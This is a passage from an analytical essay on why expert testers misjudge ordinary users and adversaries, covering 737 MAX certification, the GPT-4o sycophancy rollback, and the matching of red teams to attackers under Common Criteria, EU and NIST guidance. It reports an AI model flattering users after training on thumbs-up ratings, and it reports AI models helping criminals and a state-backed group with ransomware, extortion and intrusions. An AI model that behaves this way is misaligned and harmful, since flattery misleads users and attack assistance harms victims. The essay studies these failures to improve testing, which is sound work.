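If the manual gives a total landing distance of 1,200 metres, the airline needs a runway of 1,200 divided by 0.6, or 2,000 metres. The extra 800 metres allow for a crew that lands less precisely. In the FAA's example, the slowest landing covered about 613 metres before touchdown, 278 metres more than the formula gives. A crew that landed like this would use about a third of the extra runway and have the rest for late braking or excess speed. If the runway is forecast to be wet, the airline must normally add another 15 percent, for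 a required length of 2,300 metres.

Nobody can tell how much of this margin is for the crew's skill and how much is for the wind, the runway surface or a mistake in the aircraft's weight. A crew that lands long may have enough room only if those other factors are favourable. The margin also applies to the plan made before departure, so it doesn't guarantee the same room if conditions have changed by arrival.

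### Rating how hard the pilot worked

A good pilot can constantly correct for a bad aircraft's faults, so someone who watched only its path might see nothing wrong. When pilots rate an aircraft's handling, they therefore report how much correction, or "compensation", the task required.

George Cooper and Robert Harper published the best-known scale in 1969. It runs from 1, the best rating, to 10. *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a talk Joslin gave to flight testers, describes it as a simple flow diagram of yes-or-no questions that ends in a score. The pilot first decides whether the aircraft is controllable, then whether it allows adequate performance with a tolerable workload, and finally whether it is satisfactory without improvement. A rating of 3 means the pilot achieves the desired performance with minimal compensation, while a 6 means the pilot has to compensate extensively to achieve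 even adequate performance.

The FAA's own method has four ratings. The agency uses it, for example, to look for pilot-induced oscillations. These can develop when an aircraft responds late to the controls. The pilot corrects, sees no response and corrects further. When the aircraft finally moves, it goes too far, and the pilot's correction in the other direction may come late as well. For these oscillations, the ratings mean roughly the following:

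| FAA rating | What the pilot finds |
|---|---|
| Satisfactory | No unwanted motion, or overshoots that need at most minimal compensation |
| Adequate | Unwanted motion starts easily, and may take extensive compensation to prevent |
| Controllable | Oscillations develop and adequate performance is impossible, but the pilot can recover by easing off |
| Unsatisfactory | Oscillations can grow until the pilot releases the control or holds it still |

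A pilot who flies smoothly may never notice the problem, so the FAA has test pilots make abrupt manoeuvres and chase a moving target on a display. The target's movements should be long and complex enough that the pilot cannot learn to anticipate them, because a pilot who does may unintentionally compensate for the problem and hide it. Tracking accuracy doesn't count towards the pass, but the FAA recommends recording it to check that all the pilots were trying for the same level of performance.

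The rating needed for a pass depends on the situation. In one of the FAA's examples, the aircraft must be "satisfactory" in normal flight with everything working, but only "adequate" at the limits of its permitted flight range. After an improbable failure of a system that steadies the aircraft, "adequate" is enough in normal flight and "controllable" at the limits. Accepting worse handling in rarer situations is reasonable, since a manufacturer can't make an aircraft easy to fly under every combination of failures. But line pilots have the least practice in those situations, so the standard is loosest where a test pilot's advantage over them is probably greatest.

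At least three test pilots should carry out the oscillation tests. The FAA says other pilots can provide additional insights, but trained test pilots should do the evaluations that show compliance. CPSC, by contrast, had ordinary adults open the packages. A good argument for using experts here is that an experienced test pilot can provoke a rare oscillation safely and tell the aircraft's fault from their own, whereas a line pilot might correct the aircraft without realising it or blame themselves.

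A test pilot's rating is hard to apply to other people. If a test pilot reports minimal compensation, a line pilot might need considerable effort to make the same correction, or might not know how to make it. The test pilot could rate only their own effort and leave the certification team to estimate what it means for a line pilot, or could imagine a line pilot at the controls and rate that person's effort. The first approach keeps the observation separate from the estimate, so that somebody else can question the estimate, while the second combines the two in one number. Adding more test pilots helps to show whether experts agree, but they may all underestimate the same difficulty.

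A pilot who is coping may also have little attention left for anything else. Joslin describes the later Bedford workload scale, which measures how much spare capacity a pilot has during a task. A test pilot concentrating on a single manoeuvre may have plenty, but a line pilot may also be talking to air traffic control and working through a checklist.

Experience in airline service could show whether the test pilots' ratings were right, but Joslin argues that the usual reporting systems concentrate on pilots' errors and have no standard way to record when a pilot stepped in and prevented a problem. He proposes a new rating scale for these interventions. Because flight-test reports are often confidential, he tried the scale on reports that pilots had voluntarily sent to a NASA reporting system. Without records of interventions, line pilots could spend years correcting a fault that the test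 pilots had rated as minor, and the manufacturer might hear about it only when a pilot failed to correct it.

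## Where experts misjudge ordinary users

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA had certified the aircraft based partly on Boeing's assumptions about how airline pilots would respond if an automatic system wrongly pushed the nose down. Three airline crews faced this fault, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

### The system that pushed the nose down

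The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined how Boeing had assessed the system in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). According to the report, MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were retracted, and a sensor reported that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

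A pilot could stop or reverse MCAS's movement of the stabilizer with the trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS moved it again five seconds later if the sensor still reported a steep angle. To stop MCAS permanently, the pilots had to flip two other switches, which disconnected the stabilizer's electric trim, and then trim the aircraft by hand.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

During certification, Boeing had to rate how serious it would be if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. The possible ratings were minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and a worse rating brings stricter requirements for the design. Boeing chose "major", which covers failures that give the crew less control or more work. It told the NTSB that it had relied on four assumptions:

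- Pilots readily recognise a movement they did not command, and can counteract it with the normal controls without needing a specific procedure.
- Counteracting it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to reduce heavy control forces, for example by adjusting the trim.
- Trained crews follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, and the NTSB found them consistent with the FAA's rules and flight test guide. The second assumption is something the rules require of the design, so a manufacturer should demonstrate it rather than assume it. The third comes almost word for word from the guide's explanation of short-term control forces. It is a reasonable way to define a force limit, but it isn't evidence of how quickly a crew will act in a real emergency.

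The "major" rating was valid only if these assumptions held. An unwanted stabilizer movement is a nuisance if pilots correct the trim promptly, but it can destroy the aircraft if they don't. Michael Teal, Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX, later told congressional investigators that he had always known a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene.

### A simulator test without the alerts

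Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in an engineering simulator. The testers moved the simulated stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilot could see the trim wheel turning and the nose going down, and could feel the control column getting heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement regardless of its cause, so the testers did not simulate one.

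But on all three airline flights, the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. While the pilots in the simulator had one problem with fairly clear signs, the airline crews had several at once, and some of the alerts had their own checklists, which did not deal with the stabilizer.

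Boeing also changed MCAS during development to act at lower speeds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says the company did not redo its safety assessments for the updated system, which could move the stabilizer further. According to the NTSB, however, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a moving simulator after the change in March 2016, and Boeing kept the "major" rating. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, cites a presentation that Boeing gave the FAA after the first crash. According to that presentation, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures. Boeing had also judged that repeated activations of MCAS were no worse than a single one.

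### The three crews

The first crew was flying a Lion Air 737 MAX to Jakarta the day before the first crash. After countering MCAS several times, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down. The captain disconnected the electric trim, reconnected it, saw the problem return almost at once and disconnected it again. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely. The House Transportation Committee credits an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat with recognising the problem. The captain reported several alerts to the engineers in Jakarta but not the stabilizer problem.

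A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next day. Early in the flight, the first officer asked air traffic control to confirm the aircraft's altitude and speed because the instruments showed different readings. MCAS then lowered the nose more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots kept countering it with the trim switches instead of disconnecting the electric trim. They did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

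Nine days later, the FAA told 737 MAX pilots in an emergency directive to use the existing runaway-stabilizer procedure, which includes disconnecting the electric trim. The Ethiopian Airlines crew in the second crash apparently did this after MCAS had acted twice. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief movements of electric trim, which suggests that someone had reconnected it. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and the nose went down.

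All three crews countered MCAS with the trim switches, and two of them disconnected the electric trim, as Boeing expected of a trained crew. Boeing was wrong about how soon they would recognise the fault and how steadily they would follow one procedure while other alerts distracted them. Its assumptions failed even for the third crew, although a correct directive had been issued four months earlier. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist, told Congress that the directive gave pilots a long list of possible symptoms that did not clearly identify an MCAS failure. She also said that the signs differed significantly from those of a runaway stabilizer, which would have slowed the diagnosis.

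### A test pilot's ten seconds

Boeing had an early warning in late 2012, when one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator and described the outcome as "catastrophic". FAA guidance suggested that pilots should recognise and react to such a fault within four seconds. Boeing eventually settled on a response time of four seconds or less, which Aviation Week lists among the reasons for the "major" rating.

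If a pilot takes a few seconds longer to respond to MCAS, the stabilizer can move much farther. On both Lion Air flights, the first MCAS movement lasted 10 seconds. If the stabilizer moves at a steady rate, a pilot who responds after four seconds stops it 40 percent of the way through, while one who responds after 10 seconds is too late to stop it.

A line pilot who did not expect the fault might well have needed even longer. The session involved one pilot and an early version of MCAS, so it could not show how long a typical crew would take, but it gave good reason to doubt that four seconds was enough.

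In an internal email from November 2012, described by Fortune (2020), someone at Boeing remarked that the reaction time was long and asked whether the risk rating should go up. Boeing mentioned the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but it could not find any record of having told the FAA. Teal said he learned of the result only in 2020, while preparing for his interview with the committee's staff.

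FAA head Stephen Dickson told the committee that the agency had known MCAS could cause a runaway stabilizer, and that pilots train for this. But a Boeing test pilot, who presumably knew the procedure as well as any line pilot, still took more than 10 seconds to respond. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong, CBS News reported.

In this part of the case, the test pilot's result showed how dangerous the failure was, but Boeing kept an assumption that the result contradicted. This differs from the usual worry about test pilots, which is that they make a difficult aircraft look easy.

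### The wrong pilot and the wrong scenario

A test can mislead if the tester differs from the product's users, or if the test situation differs from the one those users will face. Boeing's assessment had both faults. The pilots presumably expected a hazard because they had come to the simulator to assess one, and the simulator showed only part of the failure.

| | Stabilizer moves, no other alerts | Stabilizer moves, with all the alerts |
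|---|---|---|
| Pilot expects a fault | Boeing's simulator assessments | A forewarned test pilot facing the complete failure |
| Pilot does not expect a fault | A surprised line pilot in Boeing's simulator | The three airline flights |

Correcting only one fault in Boeing's tests would not have shown how line pilots respond when they face every alert and don't know that MCAS is about to act. Line pilots in the same simulator might have recognised the turning trim wheel and done well because they had nothing else to deal with. A test pilot who faced every alert but knew that MCAS was about to act might have ignored the stick shaker and gone straight to the right switches.

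There is good evidence that response times depend on which pilots are tested. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR, 2019), a panel of aviation authorities that examined the MAX's certification, found a "substantial difference" between the situations of a forewarned test pilot and an unsuspecting line pilot. FAA guidance allowed one second for recognition and one to three for reaction. The FAA had written these figures for test pilots on test flights, but manufacturers seemed to be using them to predict how quickly line pilots would respond. The panel could not identify any studies that supported the figures, even as guidance. FAA studies of private pilots had found that some took many seconds, or even minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. Casner's NASA study found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the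 event. The panel therefore recommended that the FAA re-examine its standards for how long pilots need.

The evidence about the scenario is at least as strong. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. It compared the MAX accidents to the loss of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic in 2009, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the problem. The Airbus had a different design and a different fault, which makes it less likely that the MAX crews were unusually poor pilots.

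The Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, his first officer more than 4,200, and the Ethiopian captain more than 5,500. Only the Ethiopian first officer, with 207 hours, was new to the type. Some commentators blamed the pilots' training and experience. Hours don't measure how well someone handles a rare emergency, but these figures make it hard to argue that Boeing's assumptions failed only for beginners.

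The crews also lacked information that Boeing's own pilots had. In March 2016, the FAA approved Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and most 737 MAX pilots learned that MCAS existed only after the Lion Air crash. Any pilot, however skilled, will diagnose a fault more slowly in a system they have never heard of. In the November after the crash, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that "the function and trained pilot" were both part of the system, which meant that Boeing had been relying on pilots as the backup for MCAS without telling them about it.

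### What regulators and manufacturers did next

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and by September 2020 had tentatively approved several changes to its design. The NTSB was also concerned about the assessment process, because manufacturers were still using it for other aircraft. It recommended that the FAA require all airliner manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also wanted better methods for checking such assumptions, and noted that a joint FAA-industry study had found the existing methods unsatisfactory in 2002.

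A special committee that reviewed the FAA's certification process recommended tests that involve multiple failures and use trained pilots who resemble the people expected to fly the aircraft. Congress made part of this advice law in 2020. The Aircraft Certification, Safety and Accountability Act gave the FAA one year to revise its policies so that manufacturers' operational evaluations of a new type use pilots with varying levels of experience from the airlines expected to fly it.

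The same law also bars the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless the manufacturer has made realistic assumptions about pilot response times, based on test data, analysis or other technical validation. But this ban takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations that follow from an expert review, and the head of the FAA decides which regulations are necessary.

For *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), the human factors group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reviewed a dozen documents on the accidents. The group recommended that the industry develop methods for checking assumptions about crews, demonstrating realistic response times and choosing representative pilots. It accepted that manufacturers might keep using standard response times, but wanted them to validate those times under realistic conditions, including surprise. It also noted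 that the FAA had published draft guidance on safety assessments in December 2022, meant to match the European version.

The FAA therefore changed its guidance less than one might expect from the number of recommendations. In late 2025, the same industry group still found that, under American and European guidance, manufacturers were supposed to use a representative set of pilots but were given no detailed criteria for choosing them.

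### How to choose a representative pilot

GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) sets out the group's own criteria for tests in which observers watch how a crew uses the cockpit in a realistic situation. The criteria are voluntary, and employees of manufacturers wrote them, including Boeing, whose representative chairs the group. Even so, following the criteria would have prevented much of what went wrong with the MAX.

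For certification tests, the preferred subjects are line pilots, followed by pilots who support the manufacturer's customers, and then pilots who check new aircraft as they leave the factory, preferably with airline experience. Test pilots who helped develop the aircraft are the last choice. During early development, the order is roughly reversed, because subjects need to be able to explain what is wrong with an unfinished design. A test pilot who helped design the product or write the scenario should not take part as a subject. On a real flight, at least one test pilot must be on board for safety.

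The pilots should also differ from one another. GAMA recommends including some at the start of their careers, with about the minimum hours needed to fly the aircraft, and others with more than 3,000 hours. By this standard, three of the four pilots in the 737 MAX crashes were experienced. Where practical, the sample should include captains and first officers, and people from two or three different cultures or language backgrounds. A test of whether pilots can reach the controls should include people close to 5 feet 2 inches and 6 feet 3 inches tall, the shortest and tallest heights that the rules require the cockpit to accommodate.

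GAMA calls for only three to five crews, while the child-resistant packaging test uses 100 adults. Suppose one crew in five would misread a particular combination of alerts. The chance that five crews all read it correctly is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33 percent, and with three crews it is about 51 percent. A design would have to confuse about 45 percent of crews for a test with five crews to have a 95 percent chance of showing at least one mistake.

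A scenario test is meant only to show observers what crews do, including things nobody predicted. This objection would be serious if the aim were to measure how often crews make a mistake. One confused crew can reveal a design fault, and the observers can ask the pilots what they were thinking. But a manufacturer that sees no mistakes in five crews has learned little about a mistake that one crew in 20 would make, because there is about a 77 percent chance that all five would avoid it.

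Training the pilots before a test is also hard. The test crews need to know the aircraft, or observers will blame the design for problems caused by a lack of practice. But GAMA warns that a briefing which dwells on one alert may lead the crews to expect it. The training also has to match what airlines will give their pilots, and with the MAX this would have been the difficult part. If Boeing had recruited five airline crews and explained MCAS to them, they might well have passed because they knew more than ordinary pilots did.

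Line pilots have drawbacks as test subjects too. Repeated emergencies tire them, and may lower their confidence or teach them a response that is wrong on the aircraft they normally fly. Recruiting them also takes time and money, and the manufacturer may have to show them a confidential design. These are reasons to reserve them for questions that test pilots answer badly, such as what a confusing set of alerts seems to mean, and to leave dangerous manoeuvres to test pilots.

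### Ordinary users of a chatbot

An expert who tests a chatbot can also be a poor stand-in for ordinary users, because the expert knows which details to include. A mechanic asking why a car won't start will mention that it clicks when the key turns and that the headlights are dim, because these signs point to a flat battery. A driver who doesn't know this may type only that the car is dead.

Suppose the chatbot identifies the fault 95 percent of the time when it is told the important signs, but 30 percent when it isn't. If drivers mention the signs in 60 percent of conversations, the chatbot will be right in 69 percent. Some drivers will then misunderstand the answer or prefer a cheaper suggestion further down the list. If 80 percent of those who receive the right answer act on it, only about 55 percent of all drivers will fix the car. The mechanic's test would have given a score of 95 percent,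 which is accurate for the model alone but too high for drivers using it.

A developer could discover the difference by watching drivers use the chatbot, much as CPSC watched older adults open bottles. AI developers have an advantage over aircraft manufacturers because they can recruit thousands of ordinary users cheaply and give some existing customers an unfinished version. However, they also have to decide what to measure.

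### GPT-4o

In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and soon withdrew the update because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had tested the update with offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared requests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, and the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model themselves. OpenAI wrote in a second, longer account that some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

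OpenAI released the update, which had done well on other measures, despite a few testers' unfavourable impressions. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was to let the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule these "vibe checks". ISPR's *Perils of presence* also criticised the company for favouring the enthusiasm of general users over the concerns of its experts.

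OpenAI avoided both of Boeing's faults because its A/B tests used real users having real conversations. But it mistakenly treated their approval as evidence that the model was good for them. Most people enjoy compliments, so someone told that a poor business plan is brilliant may press the thumbs-up button and regret it months later. An expert tester is less likely to be swayed by praise, since the tester is watching how the model behaves and doesn't need feedback on the plan.

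The same preference had also influenced the update's training, because OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If users' approval helps both to train a model and to judge it, a fault that users like can get through both stages.

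Small tests can also miss rare problems that affect many people when a product has this many users. Suppose the update would seriously mislead one user in 1,000. An A/B test with 10,000 people would include about 10 of them, too few to affect the average rating. Among 500 million weekly users, it would mislead 500,000.

Still, the testers' warning is clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the testers did not report it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Experts who examine every update closely will probably find something odd in many of them. Suppose 2 percent of updates are seriously flawed, and testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of the flawed ones and 20 percent of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has about a 7.5 percent chance of being seriously flawed (0.016 divided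 by 0.212). A developer that cancelled every such update would usually be cancelling a sound one.

But the testers' unease would have raised the estimated probability of a serious flaw nearly fourfold, which is enough reason to spend a few days finding out what was bothering them. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a release tested for sycophancy, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also notes. OpenAI later concluded that the testers had been noticing a problem that its other measures had missed. It could have asked them for examples of conversations that felt wrong, written similar requests and counted how often the old and new versions flattered the user.

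## Which adversary the tester must match

OpenAI could test its GPT-4o update on ordinary users, but adversaries don't sign up for tests, so a developer has to decide which adversaries its red team will represent.

A bicycle lock that stops a passer-by with bare hands may last only 30 seconds against a thief with an angle grinder, so calling it secure means little without specifying the thief. Likewise, a claim that an AI model is resistant to misuse is incomplete without a description of the adversary. A developer that says its safeguards stop adversaries up to a skill of 70 still has to explain what kind of person has that skill. Older fields of security have found several ways to describe such a person.

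### A score for attacks

The Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) is the manual for an international scheme in which laboratories test the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. It rates an attack by its "attack potential", the effort someone needs to find a weakness and exploit it. The evaluator gives points for five factors:

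- **Time**, from less than a day to more than six months.
- **Expertise**, from a layman to a team of experts in different fields.
- **Knowledge of the product**, from public information to secrets that only a few of the developer's employees know.
- **Window of opportunity**, meaning how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many copies the attack uses up.
- **Equipment**, from ordinary computers and free software to specially built tools.

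According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, the general method gives up to 19 points for time, 8 for expertise, 11 for knowledge and 10 for the window of opportunity.

Suppose a company sells an encrypted memory stick. A cryptographer and a hardware specialist find a way to read a locked stick in four days. They use published information, an ordinary computer and a few sticks from a shop. Their attack scores as follows:

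| Factor | The attack | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Four days | 1 |
| Expertise | Experts in two different fields | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | 9 |

Up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and 25 or more is Beyond High. The attack on the memory stick is therefore Basic, although it took two experts. If they had also needed a closely guarded design secret, the score would be 20, or High. If they had needed more than six months instead of four days, it would be 27, or Beyond High. A layman who worked for more than six months with the same access and equipment would score 19, well above the two experts' score.

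An attack rated "Basic" in this scheme therefore needs few resources in total, but a beginner can't necessarily carry it out. A single total lets the laboratory compare very different attackers, but it doesn't show which resource the attack depends on. That omission matters to a company whose likely attackers have plenty of time and little skill.

Before the test, the developer chooses one of five levels of vulnerability testing based on who is likely to attack the product. At the second level, the product must resist attackers with Basic potential, so the memory stick would fail, and at the fifth it must resist attackers with High potential. Under Common Criteria, the evaluator should know about weaknesses from sources such as security mailing lists and bulletins at the two lowest levels. From the third level upwards, the evaluator must also search conference papers and university theses,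 and at the top two must plan a methodical search through all the design evidence.

A pass at a low level therefore leaves stronger attackers largely unexamined. Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV, which also certifies security products, notes that a second-level evaluation would not consider attacks needing Moderate potential or more. A buyer can't conclude that no such attacks exist just because the final report mentions none.

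The method gives no separate points for motivation. It treats motivation as acting mainly through the other factors, since a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the necessary expertise and resources. This is sensible for scoring an attack the evaluator has already found, but it helps little in predicting how far a particular attacker would go.

Smartcard evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of carrying it out. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) adds the two scores because both phases make up the complete attack. Suppose finding an attack scores 22 and repeating it scores 3. The total of 25 fairly describes the first attacker's work, but if that attacker publishes a script, everyone who uses it needs only the effort worth 3 points. Discovering a bypass and copying one differ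 in the same way, so a developer who wants to know about copiers should look at the second score alone.

The five factors would also work for rating an attack on a chatbot's safeguards. Knowledge of the product would include knowing how the classifiers work, and the window of opportunity would depend on how quickly the developer bans an account and how easily the attacker can open another. But someone would have to set new point values, because the existing ones, according to Common Criteria, are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for different technologies.

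### Safes and nuclear plants

A burglary rating specifies which tools a safe resists and for how long. In the United States, the testing company UL rates a safe TL-15 if its door resists common hand tools and portable power tools for 15 minutes. Higher ratings require 30 or 60 minutes, and some add cutting torches or explosives.

The minutes are "net working time", which includes only the time the testers spend using a tool on the safe, not the time they spend changing bits or discussing where to drill next. The testers are experts and can study the manufacturer's drawings first, so an ordinary burglar with the same tools should take longer. The owner can compare the rating with the time the police need to respond to an alarm. However, a TL-15 rating doesn't show how long the safe would resist a burglar with a torch.

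The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) specifies the kind of attackers that nuclear power plants must be able to withstand. Its "design basis threat" rule describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and the help of an insider. The rule also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps details such as the number of attackers secret, presumably because a real group could otherwise plan to bring more people than the plant had prepared for. Mock attackers periodically stage assaults to test the guards.

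Another NRC rule excuses plant operators from defending against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government. This is reasonable because the armed forces are responsible for national defence. An AI developer that leaves state groups out of its tests has no equivalent force to rely on, since nobody else can strengthen its model's safeguards.

### The European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains one of the clearest statements that an AI tester must match an adversary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks.

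When these companies test what a model can do, their elicitation must at least match that of the "misuse actors" in the relevant risk scenario. If the scenario involves a criminal group that would connect the model to hacking software and run it all night, typing a few questions into a chat window would not be enough. The code also asks for evaluation teams with technical expertise and subject knowledge, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

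But the companies write the scenarios themselves. A developer whose scenarios contain only lone beginners could meet the requirement with fairly weak elicitation. The code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios with an appropriate level of detail, so a regulator could object to a poor selection. But it doesn't set a minimum for how capable the attackers in those scenarios must be.

The code's glossary describes one attacker in detail, a "non-state external threat" roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to 1 million euros on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the organisation they are attacking. The definition covers break-ins, for example to steal a model. The code has no comparable description of a customer who opens an account and tries to get harmful answers.

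The requirements for safeguard tests are also looser. Signatories must test safeguards under "adversarial pressure", with state-of-the-art techniques, and to a depth that reflects how much they rely on the safeguards. The section on safeguards doesn't repeat the instruction to match the misuse actors. That instruction arguably still applies, because a safeguard test is also a model evaluation, but a company could read the code as requiring only good techniques.

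A tester can use a recognised technique without matching an attacker. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight AI developers reported about elicitation with this part of the code. The reported measures include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber tests, and scoring that counts a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Five attempts are closer than one to what a persistent user would make, but whether they are enough depends on how many the adversary would make, and a real one could easily make hundreds.

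### The American guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives more practical advice on the difference between testers and attackers in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which asks developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, which of those tasks the model could help with, and what the harm would be. One ability may need several profiles, because different attackers would use it differently. For example, a criminal organisation and a state would have different uses for a model that can find software weaknesses automatically.

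NIST recommends comparing the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker when testing safeguards. If the red team has less, the developer should give it more resources or make its task easier, for example by giving it extra model access or dividing a long task into parts. Suppose an attacker could spend six months on a five-stage task and the red team has three weeks. The developer could give the team the solution to each stage before it starts the next, so that one difficult stage doesn't use up all its time. The red team should also know at least as much about the system as an attacker could.

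As with switching off a layer of safeguards, the developer can't easily show that this help removes the attacker's whole advantage.

NIST acknowledges that a developer may not be able to simulate an attacker's time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge. A fully realistic test may also be too dangerous or unethical, since a red team can't synthesise a dangerous substance to prove that the model's instructions work. The red team therefore attempts a safer proxy task, which should be at least as easy as the real one. If the team fails at the proxy task, that is some evidence that it would also fail at the real one.

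The guidance also suggests recording the red team's composition, expertise, resources, access and time. This would let outsiders judge which attackers the team resembled, which readers of the GPT-6 Astra system card cannot do.

In an earlier consultation, the AI policy think tank IAPS (2024) asked NIST to recommend realistic simulations of "well-resourced, persistent, and highly motivated adversaries". Under the draft, developers choose the adversary based on their own threat profiles, so simulating a poorly resourced adversary could satisfy it. NIST describes the practices as voluntary, and they were still in draft when the second consultation closed in March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no later step towards a final version.

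### The people in the developers' own thresholds

The largest AI developers also publish frameworks that define which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. These thresholds often refer to the person the model would help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes three such commitments. OpenAI asks whether a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats. Anthropic asks whether it can "significantly help" individuals deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google tracks help with "high impact cyber attacks", a phrase that doesn't specify the attacker.

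The 2025 versions of the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks also had higher thresholds for stronger actors. OpenAI's applied to experts developing new biological threats, and Anthropic's applied to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. A model can therefore be below a threshold for one kind of actor and still be dangerous when another uses it.

It makes sense to set the first threshold at novices because far more people have a basic scientific education than can already make a biological weapon. A model that made novices capable could therefore greatly increase the number of possible attackers. But a developer learns little from such a threshold about the risk from a professional who needs help with one difficult step.

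The person described in a developer's threshold may also differ from the adversary a red team has to match. Someone who knows almost no biology may be very good at getting past a chatbot's safeguards, or may copy or buy a bypass from somebody who is. A developer that reasons its safeguards need only stop novices, because its threshold concerns novices, wrongly assumes that people who know little about biology also know little about AI models. The safeguard test needs its own description of the adversary, including their skill with AI and access to other people's methods.

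Vaccaro and colleagues add that the companies use different tasks, criteria and ways of reporting, so their results cannot be meaningfully compared. Two developers may report that a model gives novices no significant help when one tested science students for weeks and the other tested office workers for an afternoon.

### Misusers that developers have caught

Developers also publish reports on misuse they have detected, which can be used to check the adversaries in their frameworks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a person who used its Claude models to write ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. This person sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 and apparently couldn't have built the important parts unaided. Another criminal used Anthropic's programming tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from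 them. The report also describes North Korean operatives who relied on Claude to get and keep remote technical jobs at American companies.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more capable adversary, a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

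These adversaries can't be ranked on a single scale from unskilled individuals to skilled states. The North Korean workers had a government behind them, but some seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without the model's help. The ransomware seller ran a small operation and lacked technical skill, but knew how to find customers. A developer that describes its adversaries only as "novices" or "state actors" may therefore assume the wrong combination of skill and resources. The separate factors in the Common Criteria would describe these people better.

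The reports are weak evidence about how common each kind of misuser is. They cover only people the developer noticed, and the most careful adversaries are probably the hardest to notice. They also leave out anyone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer. Outsiders usually can't check the developer's account of who was responsible. But the reports do set a minimum for testing, because a developer that has found a state-sponsored group using its model can't reasonably treat such a group as too unlikely to include in its tests.

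### How to measure help for a novice

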